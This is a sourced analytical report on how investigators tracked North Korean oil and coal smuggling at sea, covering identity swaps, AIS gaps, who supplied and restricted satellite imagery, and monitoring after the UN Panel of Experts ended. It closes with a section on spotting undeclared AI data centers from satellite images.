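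It is less clear why cargo ships moved their trade from the ports to Ch'o-do. The UN Panel of Experts suggested three reasons: quarantine rules were in force, the ships wanted to avoid monitoring, and many North Korean ships could not enter foreign ports. The border was still largely closed in mid-2023, so it was too early to tell whether the trade would return to the ports.

The timing of the identity swaps closely matches the loss of flags. Shipping records show that the Sierra Leone registrations of the Sen Lin 01, the Vifine, the Hokong, the Unica and the New Konk all ended in October 2019. The New Konk stopped using its real identification numbers that same month, before the Panel's March 2020 report described its meeting with the Vifine. But the Panel had already explained the Yuk Tung's deception in early 2019, and the New Konk's swap avoided the flaw that had exposed the Yuk Tung.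 The New Konk probably needed a new identity because it had lost its flag, and whoever arranged the swap may have learned from the Yuk Tung case to avoid that flaw.

UN listings explain less of the change. The New Regent was listed in October 2018, which barred it from foreign ports, but it was soon delivering to Nampo in North Korea, where the ban had no effect. Most of the other direct delivery tankers were not on the list, and the committee did not act on the Panel's recommendations to add ships, according to Global Trade Review's *UN probes links between Singapore oil trader and North Korea sanctions evasion*. Even a listed ship could keep sailing. The Tong San 2 was among the first four ships the committee barred from every port, the South China Morning Post reported, yet it was off the Chinese port of Lianyungang in 2022.

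Seizures gave owners a reason to avoid ports and patrols, but they were too rare to explain any single change. Indonesia held the Wise Honest in 2018, and the United States seized a tanker over North Korean trade (McKinney, 2021, *Oil Tanker Seized by U.S. Authorities for Illegal North Korean Trade*). Most of the tankers in the Panel's reports were never held or seized.

In a September 2022 summary, the UN Panel of Experts found that the same entities, networks and vessels generally continued "using the same methodologies and in the same places", although it also mentioned some new ways of importing oil. Smugglers also kept using crude tricks. In October 2022, a Member State photographed a sanctioned North Korean ship with another ship's IMO number painted on its hull, although the two ships had very different superstructures.

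The New Konk's false name is the strongest evidence that smugglers did not always drop a trick once it was public. In March 2022 the Panel published the ship's F. Lonline identity, including its MMSI. The New Konk was broadcasting that identity again in May 2022, and it used the same name and number for the false voyage of April 2023. Its operators may not have read the report, or may not have cared, since neither the name nor the hiding place had brought them much trouble in China.

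The operators may have chosen the name F. Lonline for the false voyage because the Panel had exposed it. The voyage would mainly mislead people who already knew that the F. Lonline was the New Konk, and most of them would have learned it from the Panel. If that was the operators' reason, location spoofing is the clearest case of smugglers responding to publication. They could also have used the name out of habit. Smugglers did not need to invent spoofing, because ships in Latin American and Middle Eastern waters had already used it.

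### Was it worth publishing the methods?

Publication did have effects outside the smuggling networks. In March 2020 the UN Panel of Experts described a delivery by the Diamond 8 and recommended adding the ship to the sanctions list. Sierra Leone cancelled its registration on 7 August, saying the ship had violated the sanctions. Mongolia removed the tanker Run Da from its register in September for breaching the UN embargo.

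These decisions took away legal protection and made it harder to deal openly with ports and insurers, but they did not stop the trade. The Diamond 8 was supplying a North Korean tanker a year later. Losing a respectable flag may have pushed some owners towards false identities. Removing a ship from the register after a report can therefore make the next investigation harder, though that would be a poor reason to keep a known smuggler on it.

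Some companies withdrew after private inquiries, without having to be named publicly. The owner of a ship that had supplied paint to the Yun Hong 8 told the Panel that it would not work with the charterer again. The Panel identified the supplying ship only as "supplier vessel B". Private inquiries like this can cut off a supplier without showing smugglers how investigators found it.

Traders, however, can't check for a trick they have never heard of, and the UN Panel of Experts said it described the New Konk's identity swap in detail to help companies carry out their own checks. Such detail could have helped a South Korean shipowner who looked into a prospective customer called the Hang Yu 11 and found nothing wrong. The customer was really the New Regent, by then on the UN list, though no oil changed hands in the end. The Panel pointed out that comparing photographs would have revealed the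 difference.

Investigators can also name ships without revealing how they found them. An advisory from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, listed 28 North Korean tankers capable of transfers at sea and 18 ships believed to have supplied such tankers. Traders can easily use such lists, but a ship can evade them by changing its identity, and outsiders can't judge whether a ship belongs on them. In the disputes with China and Russia, a bare list would have been less persuasive than images and measurements that other governments could examine.

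Publishing a method hurts investigators most when smugglers can easily defeat it. For example, if investigators flag every ship with a long AIS gap, a crew can avoid the gap by broadcasting a false identity, as the Yuk Tung did. Checking a hull's dimensions is much harder to defeat. A smuggler who read about the New Konk could look for the identity of a ship of the same size, but the number of such ships is limited, and rebuilding a tanker to match another ship is expensive.

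Hastings and his colleagues write in The Conversation that enforcers will always be a step behind. That is probably true if the aim is to intercept each cargo, but the delay was often tolerable for working out afterwards which ship did what. The New Konk's fictitious voyage began on 4 April 2023, and the Panel's account of it reached the 1718 Committee four months later, on 4 August.

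## Who controls the images and tracking data?

The Panel used ship tracks from Windward, an Israeli firm, and satellite images from Planet Labs, a Californian one, to show that the New Konk's reported voyage of April 2023 was false. The Panel had no satellites or AIS receivers of its own, so it could see only what companies sold and governments chose to share. Either supply can stop, as when Planet Labs withheld its images of much of the Middle East in 2026 at the US government's request.

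### Who supplied the Panel?

The table counts the credits under figures in the maritime sections of the UN Panel of Experts' March 2021 and September 2023 reports. These credits give a rough idea of who supplied what. Some figures credit several suppliers, and a few credit only the Panel.

| Supplier credited | March 2021 (18 figures) | September 2023 (19 figures) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A Member State | 15 | 6 |
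| Windward | 3 | 9 |
| Planet Labs | 1 | 2 |
| Maxar | 1 | 2 |
| S&P Global | 0 | 1 |

Governments' share fell from 83 to 32 percent, while Windward's rose from 17 to 47 percent. The change in subject probably explains part of this. The 2021 report largely covered ships in port and at anchor, for which governments had sharp images. The 2023 report covered false names and positions more, which a map of AIS tracks shows best.

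Governments still supplied much of the closest imagery in 2023. Seven figures in that report credit a supplier for pictures of ships, and five of those credits include a Member State. Windward's tracking data showed the tanker Shundlli making voyages in May and June 2023 that looked like further oil deliveries. The Panel could not buy data showing when the Shundlli met North Korean tankers, because none of those tankers was broadcasting and the Shundlli had reportedly blocked its own signal. A Member State supplied the dates and times of the meetings.

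In 2021 the Panel relied on the International Maritime Organization's website and IHS Markit for information on ships' flags and owners. IHS Markit was the data company that issued IMO numbers on the organization's behalf. By 2023 the Panel was crediting S&P Global, which had taken over IHS Markit.

Windward said that the Panel's March 2023 report mentioned it 38 times and that it had helped with 16 of the cases. It then advertised its product as "UN-Approved Technology", although a panel's use of a tool is not a UN endorsement.

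### How can a government cut off the images?

Price limits access even without government restrictions. Suppose sharp imagery costs $10 per square kilometre. A 25-square-kilometre image of Nampo would then cost $250, but covering a 100-by-100-kilometre area of the East China Sea once would cost $100,000. At prices like these, investigators can afford to check a known place but not to search open water. Licences also commonly let customers publish an image but not share the original file, so a government that doubts the image has to buy its own copy.

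US law lets the government order American satellite companies to limit what they collect or release, but officials have often restricted access in other ways. In 2001 the government bought exclusive rights to images of Afghanistan from Ikonos, then the leading commercial satellite. In March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's accounts on a US government portal for commercial imagery, including Maxar's, and restored them within days. Maxar's satellites were still taking pictures during the suspension, but Ukraine had been getting them through an American contract.

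The 2026 restrictions tightened in steps after the war began on 28 February with US and Israeli strikes on Iran. Planet soon delayed its sharp images of the region by 96 hours and then by two weeks, according to SpaceWar. On 4 April it announced that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. In an email quoted by the Free Press Journal, Planet told customers that the government had asked all imagery providers to do this "voluntarily". The restriction covered images from 9 March onward, according to KeepTrack (2026), so it also closed part of the archive.

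Vantor, formerly Maxar's imagery business, also limited images of parts of the Middle East. Gohd's *'It probably will start a precedent'* reports that the company said it was not acting on a specific government request. The effect on customers is much the same whether a company limits images because of an order, a request or a guess about what its largest client wants.

SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet was restoring its Middle East imagery. American attacks on Iran resumed two days later. By November, limits on imagery covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where US forces had no official presence, according to Abdel-Ghani's summary of New York Times reporting, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026).

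American officials reasonably feared that Iran would use the images to target US forces. But commercial images had also revealed US strikes on civilian buildings in Iran and more damage to American bases than the Trump administration had acknowledged, so the government was restricting evidence about its own conduct, whatever its motive.

Some European companies filled the gap, but they could not match the near-real-time service of the larger American operators, according to ISS Tracker's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* (2026). The US government also had some influence over Europe's public satellites. A decision by the Council of the EU (2026) records that on 26 May the US asked the European Union to delay the release of certain Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 products by 24 hours. The EU agreed in July to the delay, which applied to images of the Gulf, according to Al Arabiya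 English's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026).

A one-day delay would hardly have affected the Panel, whose reports came out months after the events, but indefinite withholding would have seriously damaged its work. The United States had little reason to withhold anything indefinitely over North Korean smuggling, since it was among the main accusers. A military crisis over Taiwan could change that, because several of the tanker transfers took place in the Taiwan Strait, where the US would want to hide its forces as it did in the Gulf.

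### What happened to AIS data from China?

China's data security law took effect in September 2021 and its personal information law in November. Around the same time, many shore stations in China stopped sending AIS data abroad. The shipping-data firm VesselsValue recorded a drop of nearly 90 percent in signals from the country within about three weeks. The laws were not written specifically for AIS, so the station operators may have stopped sharing data as a precaution.

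Satellites could still pick up ships along the Chinese coast, but less reliably in crowded anchorages such as Ningbo-Zhoushan. The loss of shore data made ships with false identities harder to follow, because longer gaps between position reports gave two ships more time to swap names. It made no difference for coal ships sailing with their AIS off.

The loss also made AIS gaps weaker evidence. When reception is good, investigators have reason to question a 12-hour gap near the coast. Without shore data, many law-abiding ships have such gaps too, so investigators either follow more false leads or ignore more real ones.

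The UN Panel of Experts pointed out in 2023 that maritime authorities, including China's, should still be able to track ships in their own territorial waters, even those that keep their AIS off. The same report describes a gap in commercial ship databases. North Korea was acquiring Chinese coastal vessels, most of them without IMO numbers, and the Panel found no commercially available evidence of a sale until North Korea officially registered the vessel. It could identify some vessels only when they began broadcasting in North Korean waters.

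Sparse data can also make it hard to tell which of two ships was responsible. In its 2021 report, the Panel described two tankers named Bonvoy 3, with different IMO numbers. A Member State said one of them had delivered oil to North Korea, and that ship's routes and company links were consistent with that. But the Panel had so little tracking or commercial data on the other ship that it kept investigating both.

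### Does the supplier's nationality matter?

Planet and Vantor are American companies that depend heavily on US government contracts. China and Russia could fairly raise this, but there is little sign in the disputes over the Panel's work that it was their main objection.

The trade and shipping pages of the UN Panel of Experts' 2021 report contain five footnotes in which two experts asked for more corroboration. Four of them concern information from a Member State alone. One of these four is attached to a total of at least 4.1 million tons of coal, and possibly other minerals, exported to China in the first nine months of 2020. That total is the sum of two coal figures the report gives separately, so the barge shipments were in addition to the 2.5 million tons. The fifth footnote covers three sentences, the first of which says the Panel had seen suspect tankers in Chinese coastal waters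 using commercial ship databases. Purchased data was therefore also open to dispute, but none of the footnotes mentions where a supplier was based.

Getting images from a more neutral supplier would not help if the images are weak evidence. In 2023 the Panel looked into a claim that North Korea had sent ammunition to Russia by rail. Russia replied that photographs supplied "by one Member State" were "not comprehensive evidence". The Panel also could not confirm that the train in the images had carried ammunition. A Chinese satellite image of the same train might have removed the doubt about the source, but it would still not have shown what the train was carrying.

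### Can a 10-metre pixel identify a tanker?

Anyone can download images from the European Sentinel and American Landsat satellites for free. The sharpest Sentinel-2 images have 10-metre pixels, so a 100-metre tanker is ten pixels long and less than two pixels wide. That is enough to detect the ship and roughly estimate its length, but not to identify it. The Super Star and the ship beside it in May 2020, at 183 and 114 metres, would differ in length by about seven pixels, so an analyst could tell which was which. The New Konk and the ship whose identity it took would differ by less than half a pixel, which is too little to distinguish them by length.

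The same tanker is little more than three pixels long in most Landsat images, which have 30-metre pixels. Landsat is better for spotting large, slow changes, such as a growing coal yard or a new pier, and its archive goes back to 1972.

The free satellites also pass less often. With its usual pair of satellites, Sentinel-2 returns to a place about every five days. If a ship spends three days at Nampo, the chance of a pass during its stay is 60 percent. If each pass has an even chance of clear weather, the chance of a usable image is 30 percent, compared with about 88 percent for daily passes. Sentinel-2 mostly photographs land and coastal water, so its images can show an anchorage off Ningbo-Zhoushan but not a transfer in the middle of the East China Sea. Sentinel-1 uses radar, which works through cloud, but its pixels are also coarse.

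Even so, coarse images can help check sharper ones from an untrusted source. In May 2026 the Washington Post counted at least 228 damaged buildings and pieces of equipment across 15 American military sites in the Gulf. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) recounts that the Post started with 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against coarser images from Sentinel-2.

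The Iranian images provided the detail, and the European ones helped test whether something had changed at the right place and time. Images with 10-metre pixels can show that a large roof is gone, but not that a particular antenna is broken. Investigators could use the same method to check a government's image of 40 ships at anchor. A Sentinel image from the same day could show about 40 bright shapes in the right positions, but not the ships' names.

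### What could other commercial suppliers add?

Several countries sell images sharp enough to compare decks and hulls. *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021) lists optical satellites from the United States, Israel and China with pixels of half a metre or less, and radar satellites from Germany, Finland and the United States with resolutions as fine as 25 or 30 centimetres.

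Commercial radar could have helped detect the transfers that crews made in the dark, but investigators would have needed a tip or a coarser radar image first to know where to aim it. A TerraSAR-X image at its sharpest covers about 4 by 3.7 kilometres, so covering the 100-kilometre square described above would take nearly 700 images.

Images from Chinese satellites could be the most persuasive ones to show China, because Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a Chinese image of, for example, a North Korean ship beside a Chinese barge. Beijing Space View's SuperView-1 satellites take images with 50-centimetre pixels, and Chang Guang, a company in north-eastern China, runs a large constellation called Jilin-1 that also takes sub-metre images. But a Chinese company would probably be reluctant to sell an image for that purpose, and Beijing could forbid the sale, though a refusal would not prove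 anything about the ship.

Buying from Chang Guang could also cause problems with the US government. In April 2025 the US State Department accused the company of supporting attacks by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Chang Guang denied the accusation.

### Is a purchased image easier to check?

Defenders of commercial imagery argue that other people can check it, which is often impossible with an intelligence image. They are largely right, because anyone with the money can normally order the same file and see whether the Panel cropped or labelled it misleadingly.

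A second copy of the same image file can show whether the Panel altered the image, but not whether the company did. To check the company, investigators need an image of the same place taken by another satellite at nearly the same time. That is realistic for a barge that spends three days in port. It is unlikely for a four-hour transfer at sea, because the second satellite would also have had to be aimed at the right patch of water, and nobody can take the picture later.

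The second source need not be a satellite, though. In the Ever Glory case, the Panel had one Planet image of the meeting and checked its interpretation against AIS tracks and a video. Because these sources could fail in different ways, their agreement was stronger evidence than a second Planet image would have been.

Using two American suppliers is a good safeguard against technical mistakes but not against political pressure, since the April 2026 request went to all providers at once. Government images can sometimes be checked against commercial ones, as the Panel showed when it also found the barges at Nampo in Planet's images.

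Even when suppliers' data agree, some questions remain open. The UN Panel of Experts combined Windward's tracks with images from Maxar and a Member State to trace the Hung Bong 3's voyage to Lianyungang in the winter of 2022–23. China replied that the ship had both arrived and left empty, which would be unusual for a cargo ship. Another satellite could confirm where the ship was, but only a view into the hold or the port's records could show what it carried.

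### Would two suppliers or a UN service help?

The most practical protection is to have standing contracts with suppliers in at least two countries whose governments are unlikely to restrict the same images. An American and a Finnish company would be better than two American ones, although the EU's delay over the Gulf shows that allies may act together. A supplier outside that group, perhaps in India or the United Arab Emirates, would add more independence.

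A state that buys its own satellites still depends on foreign suppliers. The Emirati company Space42 has five radar satellites with 25-centimetre resolution, and Abu Dhabi decides where they point, but Space42 built them in partnership with the Finnish company Iceye. Kelevitch argues that the Gulf states have mostly exchanged one foreign dependence for another. That may understate the gain, since a supplier that can only refuse to build more satellites has less power than one that can withhold images.

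Germany bought exclusive use of dedicated Planet satellite capacity, with the data platform on European servers, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026). This should prevent other customers from getting priority over Germany. It is less clear whether the arrangement would withstand a request from the US government to the American parent company.

The UN already has an imagery service, the United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT), which maps floods, refugee camps and war damage for other UN bodies. It employs analysts but has no satellites, so it depends on images from national agencies and companies, including American ones. A similar service for sanctions could buy images from several countries, keep the original files and let all Council members inspect them. It could not force a company to sell, and a Council member that disliked the findings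 could try to block its budget or mandate, as Russia did with the Panel's.

Glaser and Niemeyer describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses satellite images to plan inspections, detect changes and check what states declare. Its inspectors have been out of North Korea since 2009, so it relies heavily on images there, as the Panel did.

An international body can make evidence easier to examine, but governments can still refuse to act on it, as some did in the case of Syria. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that a building Israel had bombed there four years earlier was very likely an undeclared nuclear reactor. The agency had satellite images, its own analysts and samples from a visit to the site, yet Russia and China voted against reporting Syria to the Security Council.

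Storing images early is much cheaper than any of this. When Planet closed access to its Middle East archive back to 9 March, customers who had already downloaded the images they needed could keep working. An investigator who buys an image as soon as a ship looks suspicious, and gives a copy to an institution in another country, can at least still show it if the supplier's government later restricts access.

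## What can investigators establish without the UN Panel?

An investigation that was still under way when the Panel's mandate ended in April 2024 gives a rough test of what the Panel contributed. In early March, North Korean tankers had begun loading fuel at Vostochny, a port in Russia's Far East. Ashley Hess, who worked on the Panel until it closed, says in the BBC's *Satellite images show Russia giving N Korea oil, breaking sanctions* (2024) that the Panel was tracking some of the ships and companies when it had to stop. Private researchers carried on and documented the visits about as well as the Panel could have. They learned much less about who was selling the oil, and most of what they did learn came from a leak.

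The researchers inherited a good deal from the Panel, so their work isn't a clean test of what investigators can establish without it. The most important group, the Open Source Centre (OSC), is a British non-profit. Its board includes Eric Penton-Voak, who led the Panel from 2021 to 2023, and its founder, James Byrne, had investigated the same trade at RUSI.

### Forty-three visits to Vostochny

The Financial Times and RUSI revealed Russia's oil shipments to North Korea on 26 March 2024. *Blood and Oil* (Byrne, Byrne and colleagues) identified North Korean tankers loading at Vostochny in dozens of satellite images. Two days later, Russia vetoed the Panel's renewal. At the start of May, the White House said that Russia had shipped more than 165,000 barrels from the port in March alone. *U.S. White House* (Holland and Nichols) reports this figure without listing the ships or explaining how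 it was calculated.

In November, the OSC published a count that others could check. Its researchers found 43 arrivals by more than a dozen North Korean tankers in satellite images of one oil terminal between 7 March and 5 November. From each ship's capacity, and assuming it left 90 percent full, they estimated that the tankers took more than a million barrels, at least twice the yearly cap. IStories' *Leaked Russian Records Reveal Obscure Firms Helping Bust North Korean Oil Sanctions* (2025) later put the OSC's total at 1.3 million.

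Governments had used the same 90 percent figure for years, but here the researchers had some evidence for it. In most cases they could see how low the ship sat in the water. The OSC's Joe Byrne told the BBC that "if the ships were any fuller they would sink", and some pictures appear to show tankers arriving empty and leaving almost full.

The conclusion also holds if the tankers were much less full. If they would have delivered a million barrels at 90 percent full, they would have broken the cap by themselves at anything above 45 percent. States had also declared about 300,000 barrels for 2024. Russia has not reported its shipments since early that year, a South Korean lawmaker told the Miami Herald, so most of the declared oil presumably came from China and never passed through Vostochny. In that case, the declared oil and the tankers' cargo together would have exceeded the cap if the tankers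 were more than 18 percent full.

The count is probably too low. Cloud covered the port all August, and the researchers recorded no visits that month. The other seven months averaged about six visits each, so the count may have missed another 140,000 barrels.

The BBC's statement that the tankers arrived with their AIS off on all 43 journeys looks wrong. The shipping newspaper Lloyd's List reported that the Chon Ma San, one of the tankers seen at the terminal in March, arrived on 19 October with its AIS on and switched it off a couple of days later. Perhaps the OSC did not count that visit, or perhaps "all" should have been "nearly all". The discrepancy doesn't affect the number of barrels, but it matters for anyone counting port calls from AIS data.

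### Why a port is easier to watch than the open sea

Unlike investigators looking for transfers in the East China Sea, the researchers knew where the ships would dock at Vostochny, so they could repeatedly request images of the same small area. Missing a visit mattered little because another tanker usually appeared within about a week.

Images of a tanker at a terminal also show more about its cargo than a picture of two ships at sea. A tanker that arrives high in the water at a Russian oil terminal and leaves low has almost certainly taken on oil, which came from Russia or at least through it. The OSC then followed the tankers back to four North Korean ports. In the Yuk Tung case, by contrast, the Panel had the supplier's invoice, which gave the quantity to the barrel, but never found out where the oil went.

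More than half of the journeys were by ships on the UN sanctions list, which Russia should have impounded on arrival. For those visits, a breach does not depend on how much oil, if any, the ship took.

Patrol aircraft help most with transfers on the open sea, especially at night. New Zealand has flown such patrols from Japan since 2018, and several other governments do the same. According to Maritime Professional's *North Korea Oil Imports from Russia top U.N. Limits* (2024), the OSC lists pictures released by patrol missions among its evidence, so even this study relied partly on governments.

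### Who was selling the oil?

Satellite images could not show who owned the fuel or who paid for it. The Panel would have written to the terminal operator and the traders to ask. In this case, the Russian news outlet IStories obtained leaked bank records of Toplivno-Bunkernaya Kompaniya (TBK), a fuel company that works out of Vostochny.

The records show that Southern Railway Expedition, a Moscow fuel trader, paid TBK regularly in 2024 for services such as "storage" and "transshipment". The timing of the payments closely matched the tanker movements in the OSC's study. The trader's revenue rose about twentyfold that year, to 18 billion rubles. The company is a strong lead, but the reporters could not establish whether North Korea bought fuel from it directly or through an intermediary. Neither company answered their questions.

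Leaked customs records also revealed that Russia sent at least 315,000 barrels of oil products to North Korea in 2024 by rail, which ship tracking could not have detected. That is nearly two-thirds of the cap. The article reporting this figure later divides 211,000 barrels among the recipients and doesn't explain the difference. One of the largest exporters was a Vladivostok company registered as a beer seller.

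One recipient, Future Electronic Company, got about 40,000 barrels. The Panel had described the company in 2019 as a front for North Korea's main arms exporter. The leak was more useful because readers who didn't recognize the name could still look up that finding.

### What has the new monitoring team added?

Eleven governments formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to continue the Panel's work outside the UN. By May 2026 it had published two reports, one on military cooperation with Russia and one on cyber activities, according to Security Council Report.

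The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team has added very little on oil. Its report *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) covers the cap in two paragraphs and a table of declared sales. It compares the 43 visits and the million barrels reported by the OSC and the BBC with the official total, which was about 60 percent of the cap, but gives no volume estimate of its own. It also says that the Panel had repeatedly found the cap breached "every year" since 2018. That is stronger than what the Panel wrote in early 2019, when it said it lacked definitive evidence for 2018.

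The same report contains no findings on coal. Lloyd's List's *Increased demand for illicit weapons trade expands North Korea-Russia maritime trade* credits the team's member states with observing six ships that carried coal and iron ore, but that finding comes from an OSC study published the same month.

Outsiders can check few of the team's pictures. Of the report's 14 figures, 11 are credited only to "an MSMT participating state", two to Conflict Armament Research, a group that examines captured weapons, and one to the OSC. The share of anonymous government material is about the same as in the maritime pages of the Panel's March 2021 report, and far higher than in those of its September 2023 report. But several captions give a ship, a port and a date, so someone could look for a commercial image from the same day.

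The report cites an unnamed state's estimate that Russian ships carried up to 9 million rounds of ammunition from North Korea in 2024. The OSC estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds for a longer period, August 2023 to March 2025. The OSC counted fewer types of ammunition, which may explain part of the gap, but readers can't tell how much because the state's method is secret.

### Coal ships with false positions

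The OSC presented its coal study to the Security Council in May 2025. It had followed six foreign-flagged or falsely flagged ships since October 2024, including the Armani and the Sophia, using much the same methods as the Panel. James Byrne told the Council that many of the ships broadcast positions in other countries while images showed them loading in North Korea, according to the record of its *9912th meeting* (2025). Seventeen of the 18 voyages in the study ended at a Chinese port.

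This is better evidence than most of what the Panel had for the coal ships off Ningbo-Zhoushan, because the OSC published the images and named the ships. UN News' *DPRK Korea* (2026) reported that, a year later, Byrne showed the Council more satellite images of ships loading banned cargo. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement on DPRK Sanctions Accountability* (2026), issued by ten governments and the European Union's diplomatic service, then listed five ships from that briefing with their IMO numbers.

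It is harder to judge whether coal leaving Rajin violates sanctions, because Russian coal may legally pass through that port. 38 North's *Coal Exports from Rason at Highest Levels in Years* (2025) reports that commercial satellite images showed coal piling up on a pier there from April 2024 and ships loading it on at least five days that year. The images can't show which country the coal came from.

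*Uptick in North Korean ships at Russian port suggests coal smuggling scheme* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that at least 13 North Korean ships broadcast positions near a coal terminal in the Russian Far East over about a month. If the ships were really there, they may have been mixing or relabelling coal. If the positions were false, the tracks could make North Korean coal look Russian on paper. Dated satellite images of the terminal could show whether the ships were there.

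### How much oil and coal in 2025?

The most-quoted figures for 2025 come from South Korea's National Intelligence Service, through an opposition lawmaker. Yonhap's *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026) gives the totals but no ship counts or method.

| Period | Cargo | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---:|---|
| March 2024 | Oil from Vostochny | Over 165,000 barrels | White House statement |
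| March to early November 2024 | Oil from Vostochny | Over 1 million barrels | 43 visits, ships 90% full |
| 2024 | Oil by rail from Russia | At least 315,000 barrels | Leaked customs records |
| 2025 | Refined oil from China and Russia | Over 3.5 million barrels | South Korean intelligence |
| 2025 | Coal exports | About 1.5 million tons | South Korean intelligence |

The oil figure is more than seven times the cap. If tankers had kept visiting Vostochny at the 2024 rate for a full year, they would have carried about 1.7 million barrels, so more than half of the total must have come by other routes or from more frequent visits. That is possible, given that the BBC puts North Korea's consumption at nine million barrels a year. But people outside the intelligence service can't test its figure as they can the OSC's.

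The coal figure of 1.5 million tons a year is surprisingly low next to the Panel's, which was 3.7 million tons for the first eight months of 2019 alone. Reuters' *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports that the Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights (NKHR), a group in Seoul, calls 1.5 million tons a "bare minimum". NKHR argues that a bulk carrier holds about 39,000 tons, so the total would take fewer than 40 shipments a year. This is a weak argument, because the trade has mostly used much smaller ships. At the 2020 averages of 6,250 tons for North Korean ships and 10,500 for Chinese barges, 1.5 million tons would take about 140 to 240 shipments.

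### Did the fleet really become so much busier?

NKHR made that argument in a study, done with the British research group Data Desk, that lists 47 high-risk vessels, according to All Eyes on Wagner's *Sailing Sanctions* (2026). The study found that sanctioned ships linked to North Korea made 25 calls at foreign ports in 2025, up from four in 2019. It also found 91 suspected ship-to-ship transfers, the most in 11 years, although the fleet had barely grown, according to Lloyd's List's *North Korea’s sanctioned fleet more active after UN watchdog goes dark*.

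None of these accounts defines a suspected transfer. Tracking services usually flag one when two ships' AIS tracks stay close together at low speed for several hours. The results depend heavily on the distance and duration chosen, and ships waiting side by side in a crowded anchorage can trigger the same alert.

A bigger problem is that ship-tracking data record only ships that broadcast. A count based on these data would have missed the Chon Ma San's earlier calls at Vostochny but included its call in October 2024, when it left its AIS on. The tanker would wrongly seem to have just started visiting the port. The OSC's images imply at least 22 visits to Vostochny by UN-listed ships in eight months of 2024, almost as many as the 25 the study found at all foreign ports in all of 2025. The study's count for 2025 is therefore probably far too low, and so is its count of four for 2019, when many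 of these ships were sailing with AIS off. If crews now hide less because Russia no longer turns them away, the recorded calls would rise even if the number of voyages stayed the same.

The study's satellite count has a different weakness, which is that it can rise with the number of images even if ship traffic doesn't. The study counted 3,756 sightings of large ships at five North Korean ports in 2025, against 783 in 2019. A ship that waits at anchor for two weeks can appear in several images, so doubling the number of images can nearly double the sightings. A fair comparison would use ships per image. The count also includes every kind of large cargo ship, so it can't measure coal. If it did, the increase would be very hard to reconcile with a South Korean coal estimate well below the 2019 level.

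Analysts can limit the effect of better detection by using the same sensor throughout. Tearline's *Quantifying Increases in Maritime Activity in Information-Denied Environments Using Open-Source SAR Data* does this for the river near Nampo, using automated counts from Sentinel-1 radar images taken between 2015 and 2025. Cloud does not affect the radar images, but analysts still have to correct for the number of images, because one of the two Sentinel-1 satellites failed in December 2021 and its replacement reached orbit three years later.

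Some of the rise is surely real. North Korea's border was closed for much of the pandemic, trade with Russia has grown enormously since 2023, and the evidence for the Vostochny visits does not depend on AIS. But the published figures aren't enough to establish that port calls rose sixfold.

### What ended with the Panel?

The Panel's letters to governments and companies may have been the most useful thing investigators lost. The Panel could not force anyone to reply, but recipients knew that a UN report would record their silence. Some replies were revealing, as when the Ever Glory's owner changed its story about the cargo. Russia's foreign ministry did not respond to the BBC about Vostochny, and ignoring a broadcaster has no diplomatic consequences. Leaks can supply some of the missing information, but investigators can't request one about a particular ship.

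The Panel's reports also had a standing that the monitoring team's reports lack. The Panel's experts included a Russian and a Chinese national, while the monitoring team consists of governments that already agree with one another. According to Security Council Report, some Council members feel that the team does not have the same authority. In May 2025, Panama, which runs one of the world's largest ship registries, still cited the Panel's final report in the Council for its account of false registrations and flag changes.

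That standing also meant that the Panel had to negotiate its text. Penton-Voak told the BBC that the Panel's Russian members had tried to censor its work. The OSC did not have to negotiate, and it published its Vostochny study 17 days after the last visit it recorded. The Panel's account of the New Konk's false voyage took four months to reach the 1718 Committee.

The loss of the Panel's recommendations for the sanctions list has mattered less, because the Committee had stopped acting on them. It has added no ships since 2018, according to Korea Daily's *North Korea accelerates illegal ship acquisitions to evade sanctions, replacing older fleet*, and fewer than 10 of the 160 North Korean ships recorded in 2024 were on the list. Governments can still nominate ships themselves. In May 2025 the United States told the Council that it would nominate the six ships in the OSC's coal study within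 days. Five of them were among seven ships nominated in December 2025, and the Committee had still not listed any of them at the end of May 2026.

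## What do construction and cooling equipment reveal about a data center?

Researchers who fear that very powerful AI systems could cause a catastrophe have proposed international agreements to limit their development. Companies train these systems in data centers, buildings full of specialised computer chips. Under such an agreement, states would declare their large data centers, and somebody would have to look for any they left out. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, six of which would use satellites to look for undeclared data centers.

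Analysts measure a data center in megawatts because its chips' electricity use determines how much power and cooling equipment it needs, and much of that equipment stands outdoors. They also measure it in H100-equivalents, multiples of the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, because the agreements would limit computing capacity. Ten thousand H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts.

One of the proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies partly on large data centers being visible from above. Tankers are visible from above too, but the Panel often couldn't tell what they were carrying. Similarly, images of a data center are good evidence of how much power and cooling it has, but much weaker evidence of which chips are inside.

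### From bare ground to a working building

The most detailed guide to these images is the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), written by a trained imagery analyst. It covers data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Most of their main parts are recognisable in images with 50-centimetre pixels, but a few need sharper images.

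| Feature | Appearance from above | Pixel size needed | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and new roofs | Bare soil, then a large pale shape | 10 metres | Any big building starts this way |
| Data hall | The largest building, with a flat, pale roof | 50 centimetres | Warehouses look alike |
| Substation | A grey lot with transformers and thin steel frames | 50 centimetres | It may be indoors, as in the United Arab Emirates and China |
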